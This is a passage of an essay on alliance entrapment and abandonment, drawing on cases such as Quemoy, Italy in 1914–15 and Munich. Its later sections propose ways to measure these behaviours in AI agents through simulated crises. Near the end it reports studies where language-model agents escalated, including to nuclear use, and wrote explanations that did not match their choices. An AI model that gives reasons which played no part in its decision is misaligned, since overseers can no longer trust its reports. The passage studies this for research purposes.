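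### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55

In September 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off its coast. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had retreated to Taiwan after losing the civil war, still held the island. The United States wanted to protect Taiwan but feared that Chiang would use American protection to restart the war. According to Benson's *Constructing International Security*, the offshore islands worried President Eisenhower's officials more than Taiwan itself did. The islands were hard to defend, and because some skirmishes started from them while others targeted them, it would be hard to tell who was to blame for a clash, which would give Chiang opportunities to provoke one.

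The United States signed a defence treaty with Chiang's government that December. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands by name, and otherwise only "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty", and said the Nationalists could not use the treaty to involve the United States in a war with China. The strategist Thomas Schelling criticised the ambiguity over Quemoy, arguing that a loophole the enemy can see makes a threat less credible.

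The treaty cannot have caused the shelling, which began three months before the signing. Nor was it the main reason the United States protected Taiwan, because the American navy had been patrolling the strait since 1950. It is harder to judge whether the alliance entrapped the United States over the offshore islands. They had little military value to the United States, yet in early 1955 Congress authorised the president to use force to protect Taiwan and related positions, and Eisenhower spoke publicly of using nuclear weapons. American leaders worried that losing the islands would damage Nationalist morale and their own credibility. Without the commitment to Chiang, they would have had much less reason to risk war over the islands.

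Both sides contributed to the crisis. Chiang's forces had raided the mainland from the islands, and China started the bombardment. The crisis ended without a war between China and the United States, so it was at most a case of entanglement in a dispute short of war. Priebe and colleagues similarly classify it as one of two Taiwan Strait crises in which entanglement contributed to American involvement but was not the only cause.

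### How often it happens

The most cited count of entanglement cases, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015), covers only the United States. Beckley examined every American military conflict from 1948, when the country signed its first peacetime alliance, to 2010, and asked how far alliance commitments had driven American involvement. The United States acquired more than sixty allies over this period, but Beckley found only five conflicts that looked like entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

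Beckley considered even these five cases doubtful. In each, the United States had other important motives, limited its support, was held back by allies, or deterred both sides from going further. Elsewhere, he found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking, or did both. When the United States fought alongside allies, it usually shared their interests, and it was often the one persuading them to join.

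Beckley attributes the low number to how the United States manages its alliances. It writes loopholes into treaties, avoids burdensome obligations, and uses explicit commitments to restrain allies as well as deter enemies. It also has many allies whose demands partly cancel out. He blames the country's excessive interventions on what the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", the habit of defining American interests too broadly and underestimating the cost of war.

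The count gives all five conflicts equal weight, although the Vietnam War killed about 58,000 Americans. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Dan Drezner, who called Vietnam "a pretty big exception" but agreed that alliances do not explain American overcommitment. A rare risk can still be serious if one case does more harm than all the others combined.

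The number also depends on what counts as an alliance. Priebe and colleagues include informal partnerships, and conclude that entanglement contributed to American involvement in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But they report that scholars have found no case of entrapment in the strict sense, where a commitment emboldens an ally and so draws the United States into a war.

### Why rare cases do not prove a small risk

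States that foresee entrapment will avoid the alliances most likely to cause it or limit what they promise. Entrapment may therefore be rare because these precautions work, even if the danger is large. Priebe and colleagues found that the United States allied with countries it considered likely to entrap it, but tried to reduce the risk by attaching conditions. The 1954 treaty with Chiang fits this pattern.

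The observed rate of entrapment can be misleading. Suppose that a state has 100 possible allies in a hypothetical case. If it gave them all a full promise, each of the sixty cautious ones would have a 1% chance of entrapping it, and each of the forty reckless ones a 20% chance, so it could expect between eight and nine cases of entrapment. If it instead allied with the sixty cautious states and only ten reckless ones, and wrote terms that cut the risk from each reckless ally to 5%, it could expect about one case among seventy alliances. That rate of 1.6% is less than a twelfth of the risk of giving a reckless ally a full promise.

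According to both Beckley's explanation and this objection, entrapment is rare because states work to prevent it. They differ on what this implies for a state or AI agent that does not take the same precautions. Beckley's figures cannot show how an agent would behave if its designers simply gave it a partner and an unconditional promise, because the United States seldom put itself in that position.

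The Strategist doubts that treaty loopholes prevent entrapment in practice. It cites the Taiwan crisis of 1958, when American leaders feared that failing to defend an ally would encourage enemies and demoralise other partners. Even when a treaty allows a government to stay out of a conflict, concern for its reputation may push it to join.

The United States is also an unusual ally. Peh and colleagues note that stronger allies generally worry more about entrapment, and weaker ones about abandonment, because weaker states depend more on their partners for protection. A strong state can insist on loopholes and walk away from a partner that objects, but a weaker state may have to accept a riskier promise. The American record therefore probably understates the risk of entrapment for weaker states.

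Finally, Beckley acknowledges that the sample is biased because it contains only conflicts. It leaves out wars that alliances prevented, so it cannot show whether having allies made the United States more or less likely to fight overall.

### Whether alliances prevent wars

Studies that compare many states over long periods have found mixed results on this wider question. Seung-Whan Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025), which covers the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, found that alliances on the whole deter war. Benson had earlier found a modest effect when allies promised to help only if an enemy attacked, with outsiders 18% less likely to start a conflict with a member. Other types of deterrent promise did not prevent violent conflict, and promises that allowed members to strike first could increase it.

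Selection affects these studies too, since states that expect to be attacked have more reason to look for allies. Campbell (2019) modelled the decision to form an alliance together with its consequences, and found that alliances neither deter nor provoke aggression. Williams (2026), in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, regards the debate as unsettled even after Choi's work. Williams's own test, on data from 1816 to 2014, found no significant effect, but its crude measure counted defence pacts whether or not they applied to the enemy in question.

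An average can also hide opposite effects. Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, reanalysed the data from both sides of an earlier debate. The results suggested that alliances deter when the opposing sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when there is no such history.

Even if Choi is right about the average, a particular ally could still end up in more wars. Leeds, who maintains a widely used database of alliance treaties, argues that defence pacts make war less likely but also make the United States more likely to join if an ally is at war. Suppose that, without a pact between A and B, C has a 10% chance of attacking B in a given period, and A would join one such war in five. A's risk of war is then 2%. If a pact cuts the chance of attack to 4% but A now joins four times in five, A's risk rises to 3.2%, although B is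 attacked less than half as often. The pact would reduce A's risk only if it cut the chance of attack below 2.5%.

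## What counts as abandonment

A partner abandons its ally when it fails to give promised or expected help that it could have given. Leaving the alliance or changing sides also counts. In the earlier example, A signs a pact with B but stays out of one war in five. Whether A has abandoned B each time depends on what A promised and what it was able to do.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusing to fight | Kenya stayed out in 1977 when Somalia invaded its ally Ethiopia |
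| Giving too little | France declared war on Germany for Poland's sake in 1939, but advanced only a few kilometres |
| Making a separate peace | Russia left the First World War in 1918, having promised Britain and France in 1914 that it would not do so alone |
| Changing sides | Italy went to war in 1915 against its ally Austria-Hungary |
| Withholding diplomatic support | Germany declined to back Austria-Hungary in the Balkan crisis of 1913 |

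The definition covers expected help because allies count on more than the treaty requires. Snyder called this the "alliance halo". *What Allies Want* (Henry, 2020) describes it as a felt obligation to support an ally on lesser matters, or at least not to damage its interests. Allies can disagree about how far the obligation extends, so one government can feel abandoned while the other believes it has kept its word. Henry cites a 1961 American memo that noted "a wide discrepancy" between the American and Nationalist Chinese readings of their 1954 treaty.

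Giving too little help is the hardest form of abandonment to judge. In May 1939 French generals told Poland that France would attack Germany with its main forces about two weeks after mobilising. France went to war that September, so it kept its promise if the test is whether it fought on Poland's side, but Poland got almost no help from this and fell within five weeks.

### Cases that look like abandonment

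A state passes the buck when it leaves others to oppose a threat. If it has promised nothing to anyone, it has no ally to abandon. Buck-passing is also abandonment when a state that has promised to fight holds back in the hope that others will fight instead.

An ally free-rides if it keeps a small army because a stronger partner will protect them both. It may still send what forces it has if war comes. Free-riding becomes abandonment only when the ally falls short of something specific that it promised or that its partner had good reason to expect.

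A treaty that does not require a state to help an ally in a war can coexist with another that does. The United States belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) but had limited its obligation to communist aggression, so the treaty did not require it to help Pakistan, another member, when India attacked in 1971. Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that a separate 1959 agreement between the United States and Pakistan did apply.

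An ally may also be unable to help. Henry imagines a state whose two allies are attacked at once when it has enough forces to save only one, so it must break its promise to the other. Inability is a weaker excuse when the state caused it, for instance by promising the same army to two partners.

### Italy, 1914–15

The definition applies differently to two decisions Italy made. In August 1914, Italy stayed neutral when its Triple Alliance partners, Germany and Austria-Hungary, went to war. In May 1915, it attacked Austria-Hungary.

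The Triple Alliance treaty did not oblige Italy to fight in 1914. In the translation published by GHDI, an archive of German historical documents, Article II bound Italy to help Germany against French aggression "without direct provocation". Article III required all three members to fight if two or more outside great powers attacked a member that had not provoked them. Italy's prime minister, Antonio Salandra, argued that the obligation had not arisen because Italy's partners had declared war first.

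Austria-Hungary had also neglected its own obligations. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, a supplement of 1887 required Austria-Hungary and Italy to inform each other of their intentions in the Balkans where necessary, and to compensate each other if either gained territory there. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum without consulting Italy. Italy's partners also didn't expect it to fight. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Italy)*, Germany and Austria-Hungary asked only that it remain neutral. Italy therefore didn't withhold any help that it had promised or that its partners expected.

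Salandra's legal argument was sound, but it was probably not his only reason. He faced a strong anti-war majority in parliament, according to the 1914-1918-online article on Italy's path into the war, and France, Russia and Britain began making offers in the first days of August. Italy might have stayed out even if the treaty had applied. An ally's sound excuse for refusing once does not show that it would have helped in a case the treaty covered.

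By October 1914 Prime Minister Salandra was saying that "sacro egoismo", or sacred egoism, should guide Italy. On 26 April 1915, after being promised large territorial gains, Italy signed the Treaty of London, which committed it to enter the war against its allies. It renounced the Triple Alliance only in early May, so for about a week it had obligations to both sides. It declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May.

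Italy abandoned its allies by changing sides, and the defence that justified its neutrality does not excuse this. Even when a member felt threatened and went to war first, Article IV required the others to observe a benevolent neutrality. Italy replied that Austria-Hungary had broken the treaty by attacking Serbia without prior agreement. That may have entitled Italy to leave the alliance, but Italy committed itself to the other side before leaving.

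### France and Czechoslovakia, 1938

France promised in 1925 to come to Czechoslovakia's aid at once if Germany attacked it without provocation. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region where most of the country's three million German speakers lived and its fortifications stood. On 21 September the French and British envoys told President Edvard Beneš to give the region up, and warned that France would not fight if Czechoslovakia refused and war followed. At Munich on 30 September, Germany, Italy, Britain and France agreed on the transfer with no Czechoslovak representative present.

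France withheld help that Czechoslovakia had every reason to expect, though it did not break the literal terms of their treaty, because Germany never attacked. Germany had no need to attack, because Czechoslovakia could no longer safely refuse German demands once France had withdrawn its support.

France could have helped Czechoslovakia by attacking Germany from the west. Germany had concentrated its army against Czechoslovakia, which had mobilised more than a million men, and left its own western border thinly held. France had no border with Czechoslovakia, and the head of its air force, General Joseph Vuillemin, warned that Germany would destroy his planes within weeks. An attack might not have saved Czechoslovakia, but the definition requires only that France could have helped.

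Fear of heavy losses in a war explains the French decision better than fear of a reckless ally does. Czechoslovakia had not provoked Germany, so if France had fought only to keep its promise, that would have been entanglement, not entrapment.

Britain had no alliance with Czechoslovakia, so it could press the country to surrender without abandoning an ally. The Soviet Union had promised in 1935 to help only if France did so first. When France deserted Czechoslovakia, the Soviet obligation never took effect.

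### How often allies keep their promises

Researchers who measure reliability usually start with a list of wars. They find which warring states had allies, check whether the treaty applied, and record what each ally did. The results vary widely.

Alan Sabrosky's 1980 study gave the first low figure, which Storm reports as 27% in one place and 20% in another. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found 74.5%. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied nearly the same rules to a longer period and found 50%. The newest estimate, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), uses updated records and alternative coding rules.

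| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | All alliances, whatever the terms | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Promises that applied to the war in question | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Alliances that a war invoked | About 67% |

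Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from checking what the treaties required. Sabrosky asked whether states joined their allies' wars. By that test, a state that had promised only to consult its ally or stay neutral failed if it did not fight. Leeds and colleagues pointed out that many treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They also counted promises of neutrality and non-aggression, which a state can keep by doing nothing. This helps explain why the rate for defence pacts alone is lower.

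The next drop comes from the period covered. By Storm's figures, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data include 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. Allies kept their promises in 42 of these 102 cases. Six of the 42 were in the later period, a rate of 14%, which leaves 36 of 59, or 61%, for the earlier one.

States may have become less likely to honour their alliances after 1945, but the sample is so small that a few repeated cases strongly affect the result. The Arab League's defence treaty accounts for seven of the violations. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 accounts for three, because Hungary had overlapping treaties with the Soviet bloc states. The 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador adds two under the main inter-American treaties, even though both countries were members and no other member could have fought for both. Chiba and colleagues also find lower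 reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but they attribute the multilateral figure to a few closely related cases.

The choice of wars matters as well. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list includes only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, so it omits the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual-defence clause. Any such list also omits Czechoslovakia in 1938, because it gave way without a war.

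Finally, the rules recognise only two outcomes. An ally counts as having joined a war if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered 100 battle deaths, and anything less is a violation. In the second Taiwan Strait crisis, which began in August 1958, China resumed its bombardment of Quemoy and blockaded the island. The United States supplied the Nationalists with air-to-air missiles that helped them win the air battles, escorted their supply ships and landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. By late September the supply crisis was over. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger". Berkemeier and Fuhrmann still count its response as a broken promise, but it was not abandonment under the definition used here.

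### Why the tested alliances are unusual

Alliances tested by war are a poor sample of all alliances because enemies choose whom to attack. If an ally looks certain to help, an attack is less attractive and the promise may never be tested. The alliances that are tested will therefore tend to be those that looked doubtful beforehand. Storm found that wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO's European members do not appear among the cases in which the United States had to decide whether to defend an ally.

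Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 alliances are firm, with allies who would help nine times in ten, and 20 are weak, with allies who would help three times in ten. If every alliance faced a war, allies would keep 78% of their promises. But if enemies attack 5% of the firm alliances and 40% of the weak ones, there will be four wars involving firm alliances and eight involving weak ones. On average, allies will help in six of these twelve wars, so a researcher who calculates the rate from them will report 50% instead of 78%.

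A second kind of selection works in the opposite direction. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* used changes in allies' military strength, which outsiders can observe, as a sign that a commitment had become doubtful. Unreliable alliances were more likely to be the target of disputes, but those disputes were the least likely to escalate, plausibly because a state that expects no help gives in. If half of the eight weak alliances in the example end their disputes by giving in, only eight wars remain and the observed rate rises to 60%. That rate still understates reliability across all alliances, and it leaves out the four states that gave in because they expected no help, as Czechoslovakia did.

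Nieman and Gibler argue that alliances in peaceful regions seldom break because they are seldom tested, so an unbroken record may not be evidence of good faith. Democracies are more common in such regions and can therefore look like better allies than they are.

### Whether a broken promise damages other alliances

Governments often fight for an ally because they fear what their other allies would conclude if they did not. President Lyndon Johnson defended the Vietnam War this way, saying that if the United States were driven out, no nation could again have the same confidence in American protection. On this view, loyalty is a character trait. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing wrote that a state can earn "loyalty credit" by supporting its allies and draw on it later. A state that deserts one ally would then lose credit with all its allies.

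The best evidence that breaking commitments damages a state's reputation comes from records of who signs treaties with whom. Among the studies Narang and LeVeck review, Gibler (2008) found that states that had honoured their commitments were more likely to find allies later. Mattes (2012) found that partners of previously unreliable states wrote more precise treaties, with more military institutions to back them. Narang and LeVeck's own results suggest that governments spread the risk by placing unreliable states in large alliances or by signing more pacts with others. A state that breaks its commitments can therefore still find allies, but on worse terms.

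The penalty for violating an alliance depends on how common violations are in the region, and it fades over time. *How International Reputation Matters* weighted each violation by how common violations were in the region at the time. Malta's single violation in 1987 scored 81, and Mali's in 1960 scored 6. The weighted score predicted which states would gain fewer new alliances, while a simple count of violations was a weak predictor. After one violation, a state's chance of gaining a new ally dropped immediately, then recovered over about fifteen years. These are correlations, and a state in a dangerous region may both break more promises and attract fewer partners for reasons unrelated to its reputation.

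Jonathan Mercer argues against fighting for reputation. He holds that people explain behaviour they like by circumstances and behaviour they dislike by character. If A defends B, A's other allies will think it had an interest in doing so, and will not conclude that it would defend them too. A therefore has no reason to fight merely to earn a reputation for loyalty. If A deserts B, its other allies may see a flaw of character, but they will not always expect A to desert again, because they judge its next decision by its interests and capabilities at the time.

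Henry accepts that events in one alliance affect others, but rejects the assumption that allies always want to see loyalty. Allies want evidence that a partner's interests match their own, and sometimes they would prefer that partner to disappoint another ally. Henry's archival research on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 found that most of America's other allies were urging it to make Chiang Kai-shek withdraw from the disputed islands, because they feared a larger war.

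Evidence from other periods is consistent with this. In work on the Vietnam War described in ISSF's *Article Review 112*, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel argue that allies often oppose a protector's distant wars because they fear the cost will leave it unable to defend them. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign-policy elites in 26 countries allied or aligned with the United States and found that they feared entrapment as much as abandonment.

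Henry's argument is compatible with the treaty records. The records show the average penalty when states look for new allies, whereas Henry examines how existing allies react to one decision. In the earlier example, A would have lost three points by breaking its word (*r* = 3), enough to make it fight. But if its other partners fear the war, they may not punish A for staying out, and may even trust it more. Then *r* falls to zero or below, and A does better by staying out. If those partners instead expect to need the same kind of help against the same enemy, *r* could be far higher than 3.

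## How to detect either one in the behaviour of AI agents

Researchers can run the same simulated crisis with AI agents many times and remove the alliance promise from half of the runs. This lets them measure entrapment, abandonment and moral hazard directly, provided that nothing else changes. Historians, by contrast, can only infer what Germany would have done in July 1914 without its treaty with Austria.

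### Measuring entrapment

If agent A joins partner B's war, that is entrapment only if B's own conduct caused the crisis and A would not have joined without its promise to defend B. Testing for both takes four conditions, which vary whether A has made the promise and whether B escalates. In the island crisis, B would seize the island in two conditions and leave it alone in the other two. The results below are invented, with 100 runs in each condition.

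| | A has promised to help B | A has made no promise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B escalates | A fights in 62 runs | A fights in 35 runs | 27 |
| B does not escalate | A fights in 10 runs | A fights in 8 runs | 2 |

When A has made a promise to B and B escalates, A goes to war in 62% of runs. When B escalates but A has promised nothing, A still goes to war in 35% of runs, perhaps because it has its own reasons or because it escalates in any crisis. A researcher who ran only the first condition would wrongly count all 62% as A following its ally into war. The promise adds 27 points when B escalates. It also adds 2 points when B does nothing, possibly because a prompt that mentions a military alliance makes the whole situation look more warlike. The difference, 25 points, is the part of the promise's effect that depends on B's escalation.

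Even with 400 runs, this estimate is rough. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 40 points. Halving its width would take four times as many runs.

The researchers should script B's moves. If B is a second agent that reacts to A, it may escalate mostly in runs where A has already been aggressive, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute A's behaviour to B. The two versions should also match apart from the promise. A fishing agreement of the same length could replace the defence treaty in the version without one, so that both describe A and B as friendly states with the same interests.

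A further set of runs, in which C attacks B without provocation, would distinguish entrapment from entanglement. If an agent joins as often after B has seized the island as it does in these runs, it is ignoring who caused the crisis.

### Measuring abandonment

The test for abandonment uses runs in which C attacks B and the promise clearly applies. Suppose A gives no help in 40 of 100 such runs, but in 15 of those 40 it could not have helped, because it had no forces within reach or the program rejected its orders. Excluding those 15 leaves 85 runs. A failed to help in 25 of them, so the abandonment rate is 25/85, or 29%.

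The researchers should decide what counts as being able to help before the runs begin, and judge it from the state of the game. An agent's explanation is poor evidence, since an agent that prefers not to fight can write that it is unable to. An agent can also cause its own inability to help. If A had no forces within reach in 6 of the 15 runs because it had sent them on a venture of its own after signing, those runs count as failures, and the rate rises to 31/91, or 34%.

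If A fails to help B because the promise has dropped out of A's memory, the run counts as abandonment, since A could have helped and B is left alone. But these runs need separate treatment because the remedy is a better memory, and a more strongly worded promise would not help. Researchers can identify them from the log of prompts.

The researchers should also measure how often A helps when it has promised nothing. A helped in 60 of the 100 runs with a promise. If it helps just as often without one, A has an interest in B's survival, and the promise adds nothing. The researchers should also record how much help arrived and how soon. A simple yes or no would repeat the problem with the war records, which count American help at Quemoy in 1958 as a broken promise.

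Real enemies tend to attack alliances that already look doubtful, which is another weakness of those records. A simulation can avoid this by scripting C to attack firm and doubtful alliances equally often.

### Measuring moral hazard

To measure moral hazard, the researchers test B, script A and C, and compare how often B escalates with and without A's promise. If B seizes the island in 45 of 100 runs with the promise and 30 of 100 without it, the difference is 15 percentage points. B's demands in negotiation are also worth recording, because moral hazard can occur without a war.

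Combining this with the entrapment figures shows how much the promise raises A's overall chance of war:

- Without a promise, A fights in 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 8% = 16.1% of crises.
- With a promise, A fights in 0.45 × 62% + 0.55 × 10% = 33.4%.
- If the promise changed A's behaviour but not B's, A would fight in 0.30 × 62% + 0.70 × 10% = 25.6%.

Of the 17.3-point rise, 9.5 points come from A's own response to its promise and 7.8 from B's greater boldness. Only the 7.8 points could count as entrapment under the stricter definition, which requires the commitment itself to have emboldened the ally.

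### Escalation that comes from the game

An agent may fight because of how the researchers built the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the designers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

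League and Dawson suspect that specified goals explain why escalation was almost universal in Payne's nuclear crises. They cannot be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a fixed menu. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead point to the text that models learn from, which covers threats and resolve in depth but has much less on ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. They add that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that never reach the training data. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two simple changes by the user substantially reduced escalation in a game modelled on that of Rivera and colleagues. This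 suggests that changing the set-up can reduce the tendency to escalate, whatever its origin.

The four-condition design partly solves this problem. If the game pushes A towards war equally in all four conditions, the push cancels out when the researchers subtract one condition's result from another's. The subtraction works less well when A is almost certain to fight anyway. If A fights in 95 of 100 runs without a promise, the promise can add at most 5 percentage points, so a strong effect would look like a weak one.

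The prompt can also contain the judgment being tested. Payne's alliance scenario includes a warning to the leader that appearing weak will trigger "a cascade of defections". A model that escalates may be relying on that warning, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would judge the consequences of refusing an ally. A test of entrapment should describe the other allies and let the agent judge those consequences itself.

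To find the source of escalation, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of one model. The runs would differ in whether the players are given goals and whether they choose their moves from a menu or freely. Varying the promise and the partner's conduct as well, in every combination, would make sixteen conditions, or 1,600 runs at 100 per condition.

A model's advice can also change when a question is repeated or slightly altered. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, and put every version of each question to every model five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike most often when they were advising North Korea. Three chose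 these options more often when added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The paper also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Some of these differences may be sensible, since North Korea and France are in different positions. But an experiment on promises has to keep them from varying with the promise. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options on every run, because models tend to favor certain positions in a list. They also averaged the answers within each scenario before comparing models, because even a thousand answers about one crisis are evidence about only that crisis. In the invented experiment above, the interval of 10 to 40 points applies only to the island dispute. A general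 claim about promises would need many different disputes, even if each had fewer runs. Jensen and colleagues deliberately left present-day alliances out of their scenarios, so their results do not show whether an agent treats some allies better than others.

### Errors by the judge

In many simulations a separate model, the adjudicator, decides what each move achieves. It may have to decide whether sending ships "to observe" counts as joining a war. It can also invent plans for the players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), which describes an early system of this kind called Snow Globe, lists this among the most common faults in adjudication. Such an error could put A into a war it never chose to join.

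In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much game outcomes depend on the AI judge. The study took 378 player actions from nine games, kept every die roll fixed, and had AI judges set the number each roll had to reach. When the judges started from a difficulty set by the rulebook and could adjust it, a second run by the same judge changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes, compared with 14% to 16% when the judges set the difficulty themselves. Switching to another company's model changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than a second run did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. The judge's freedom to set the difficulty therefore mattered more than which of the two models was used.

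Totals can conceal these changes. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because the reversals ran in both directions. Random errors of this kind shrink the measured difference between conditions. If a judge misclassifies one run in ten regardless of condition, a true entrapment effect of 25 points will appear as 20. An error that depends on the condition is more serious. A judge that has read the treaty may classify A's ships as there to fight on that basis alone, which would create an effect where none exists.

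The simplest remedy is to do without a judge. If the agents choose from a fixed menu, a rule can determine from the logged moves whether A fought. If they write their own moves, the judge should not see whether A had made a promise, and the researchers should run the judge twice. Epstein also recommends reporting how many rulings support each conclusion, since one published finding from the exercise he studied rested on only 15. His tests measure only consistency, so they would not detect a judge that is consistently wrong.

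### Agents that resemble people only in part

Entrapment and abandonment are ideas about states, which people run. We can learn about states from AI agents only if the agents behave as people would, and several studies have checked whether they do.

Agreement between models and people may weaken when an alliance comes under strain. Solopova and colleagues compared six models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did little or no better than chance in the second round. A crisis over an ally takes several rounds to develop, because B has to act and C respond before A faces its choice.

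The way the models played probably explains part of this drop. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The published prompt calls for both rounds, and every country's decisions, in a single reply, so the models had no results to respond to. In a fair comparison, both groups would get the same news between rounds, and a separate agent would play each country.

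In an earlier comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national security experts in 21 teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played simulated teams. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4, the more capable model, matched them on only 8. Both models are long obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but two other findings still suggest useful checks. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also did not significantly change their choices. A researcher who writes "B is reckless" in a prompt should therefore confirm that B then acts recklessly.

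A more recent test at George Mason University's National Security Institute suggests that agents have improved in some respects. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* reports that an AI system playing Russia against NATO defence attachés behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on them, but was weaker at modelling leaders' psychology and friction between institutions. That friction can decide how an ally behaves. In 1914 the German government gave Austria conflicting advice, which a single agent playing Germany would be unlikely to do. Separate agents for the chancellor and the general staff might reproduce this behaviour better.

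A group of agents can also match a group of people overall even when the individual agents behave differently from individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player, linked to several neighbours, chose every round whether to cooperate with them or exploit them. They tried nine models and kept the one whose average came closest to the human result. As in the human experiment, cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off. But when the players were arranged on a regular grid, cooperation rates varied far more between people than between agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the agents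 choose at random brought some of the totals closer to the human data, but it didn't make the agents' responses to their neighbours any more like people's.

Totals can mislead in the same way about alliances. Suppose 100 different agents each play A once, and 62 join B's war. Every agent may have a 62% chance of joining, or 62 may be certain to join and 38 certain to refuse. Only in the second case could B learn from past crises which partners to rely on. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to run each agent, with its own model and instructions, many times and report how much the rate of joining varies between agents.

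Agents' moves can be compared with historical records as well as with student exercises and laboratory games. Adl and Williams compare their agents' moves with a record of how governments acted in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This brings the comparison closer to real decisions, but the record, like Beckley's count, leaves out crises that an alliance prevented.

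### Remembered history

League and Dawson report in War on the Rocks that in a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. An agent that backed Austria in 1914 just as automatically would look entrapped even if its promise to Austria had no effect on its choice.

Hua and colleagues changed the country names, but a model could still recognise 1914 from the murdered heir, the ultimatum and the two blocs of allies. Jensen and colleagues went further and rewrote each situation until it no longer described a particular case. League and Dawson suggest starting with the exact historical record and gradually changing it until the model stops repeating history. For an alliance, the obvious thing to change is the treaty. If the German agent backs Austria just as often in a version of 1914 where the two have no treaty and no common interests, the model's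 memory of the real events is a likelier explanation for that support than the treaty.

Models have also learned from the literature on deterrence that Panda and Reddie describe, which includes a great deal about credibility and commitment. An agent that writes about losing its allies' trust may therefore be repeating the textbook account of such crises, even if something else determined its move.

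### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Agents that write out their reasoning seem to provide a private record made at the moment of decision, which historians rarely get. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* treats this as a key advantage of the method. Its agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the study found recognisable strategic logics in their justifications. Such reasoning can suggest why A joined a war but cannot establish the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its choice.

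The models' explanations in Solopova and colleagues' study appear to show such a gap. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, yet the most common theme in the explanations was stability and de-escalation, at 34% to 38%. But part of the gap may come from the labels. The category included deterrence and signalling to adversaries, so a threat meant to deter would have counted as "de-escalation". Another language model assigned the labels, and people checked only some of them.

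A better test is to change the circumstance the agent gives as its reason. Suppose A writes that it joined B's war because its other allies were watching. Researchers can rerun the crisis with no other allies, or with a promise that no one else knows about. If A now joins in 30 runs instead of 62, the stated reason probably mattered. If it still joins in about 62, something else explains the decision. The same method works for abandonment. If an agent writes that it lacked the forces to help, researchers can give it more forces and see whether it then helps.

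### Testing agents or forecasting states

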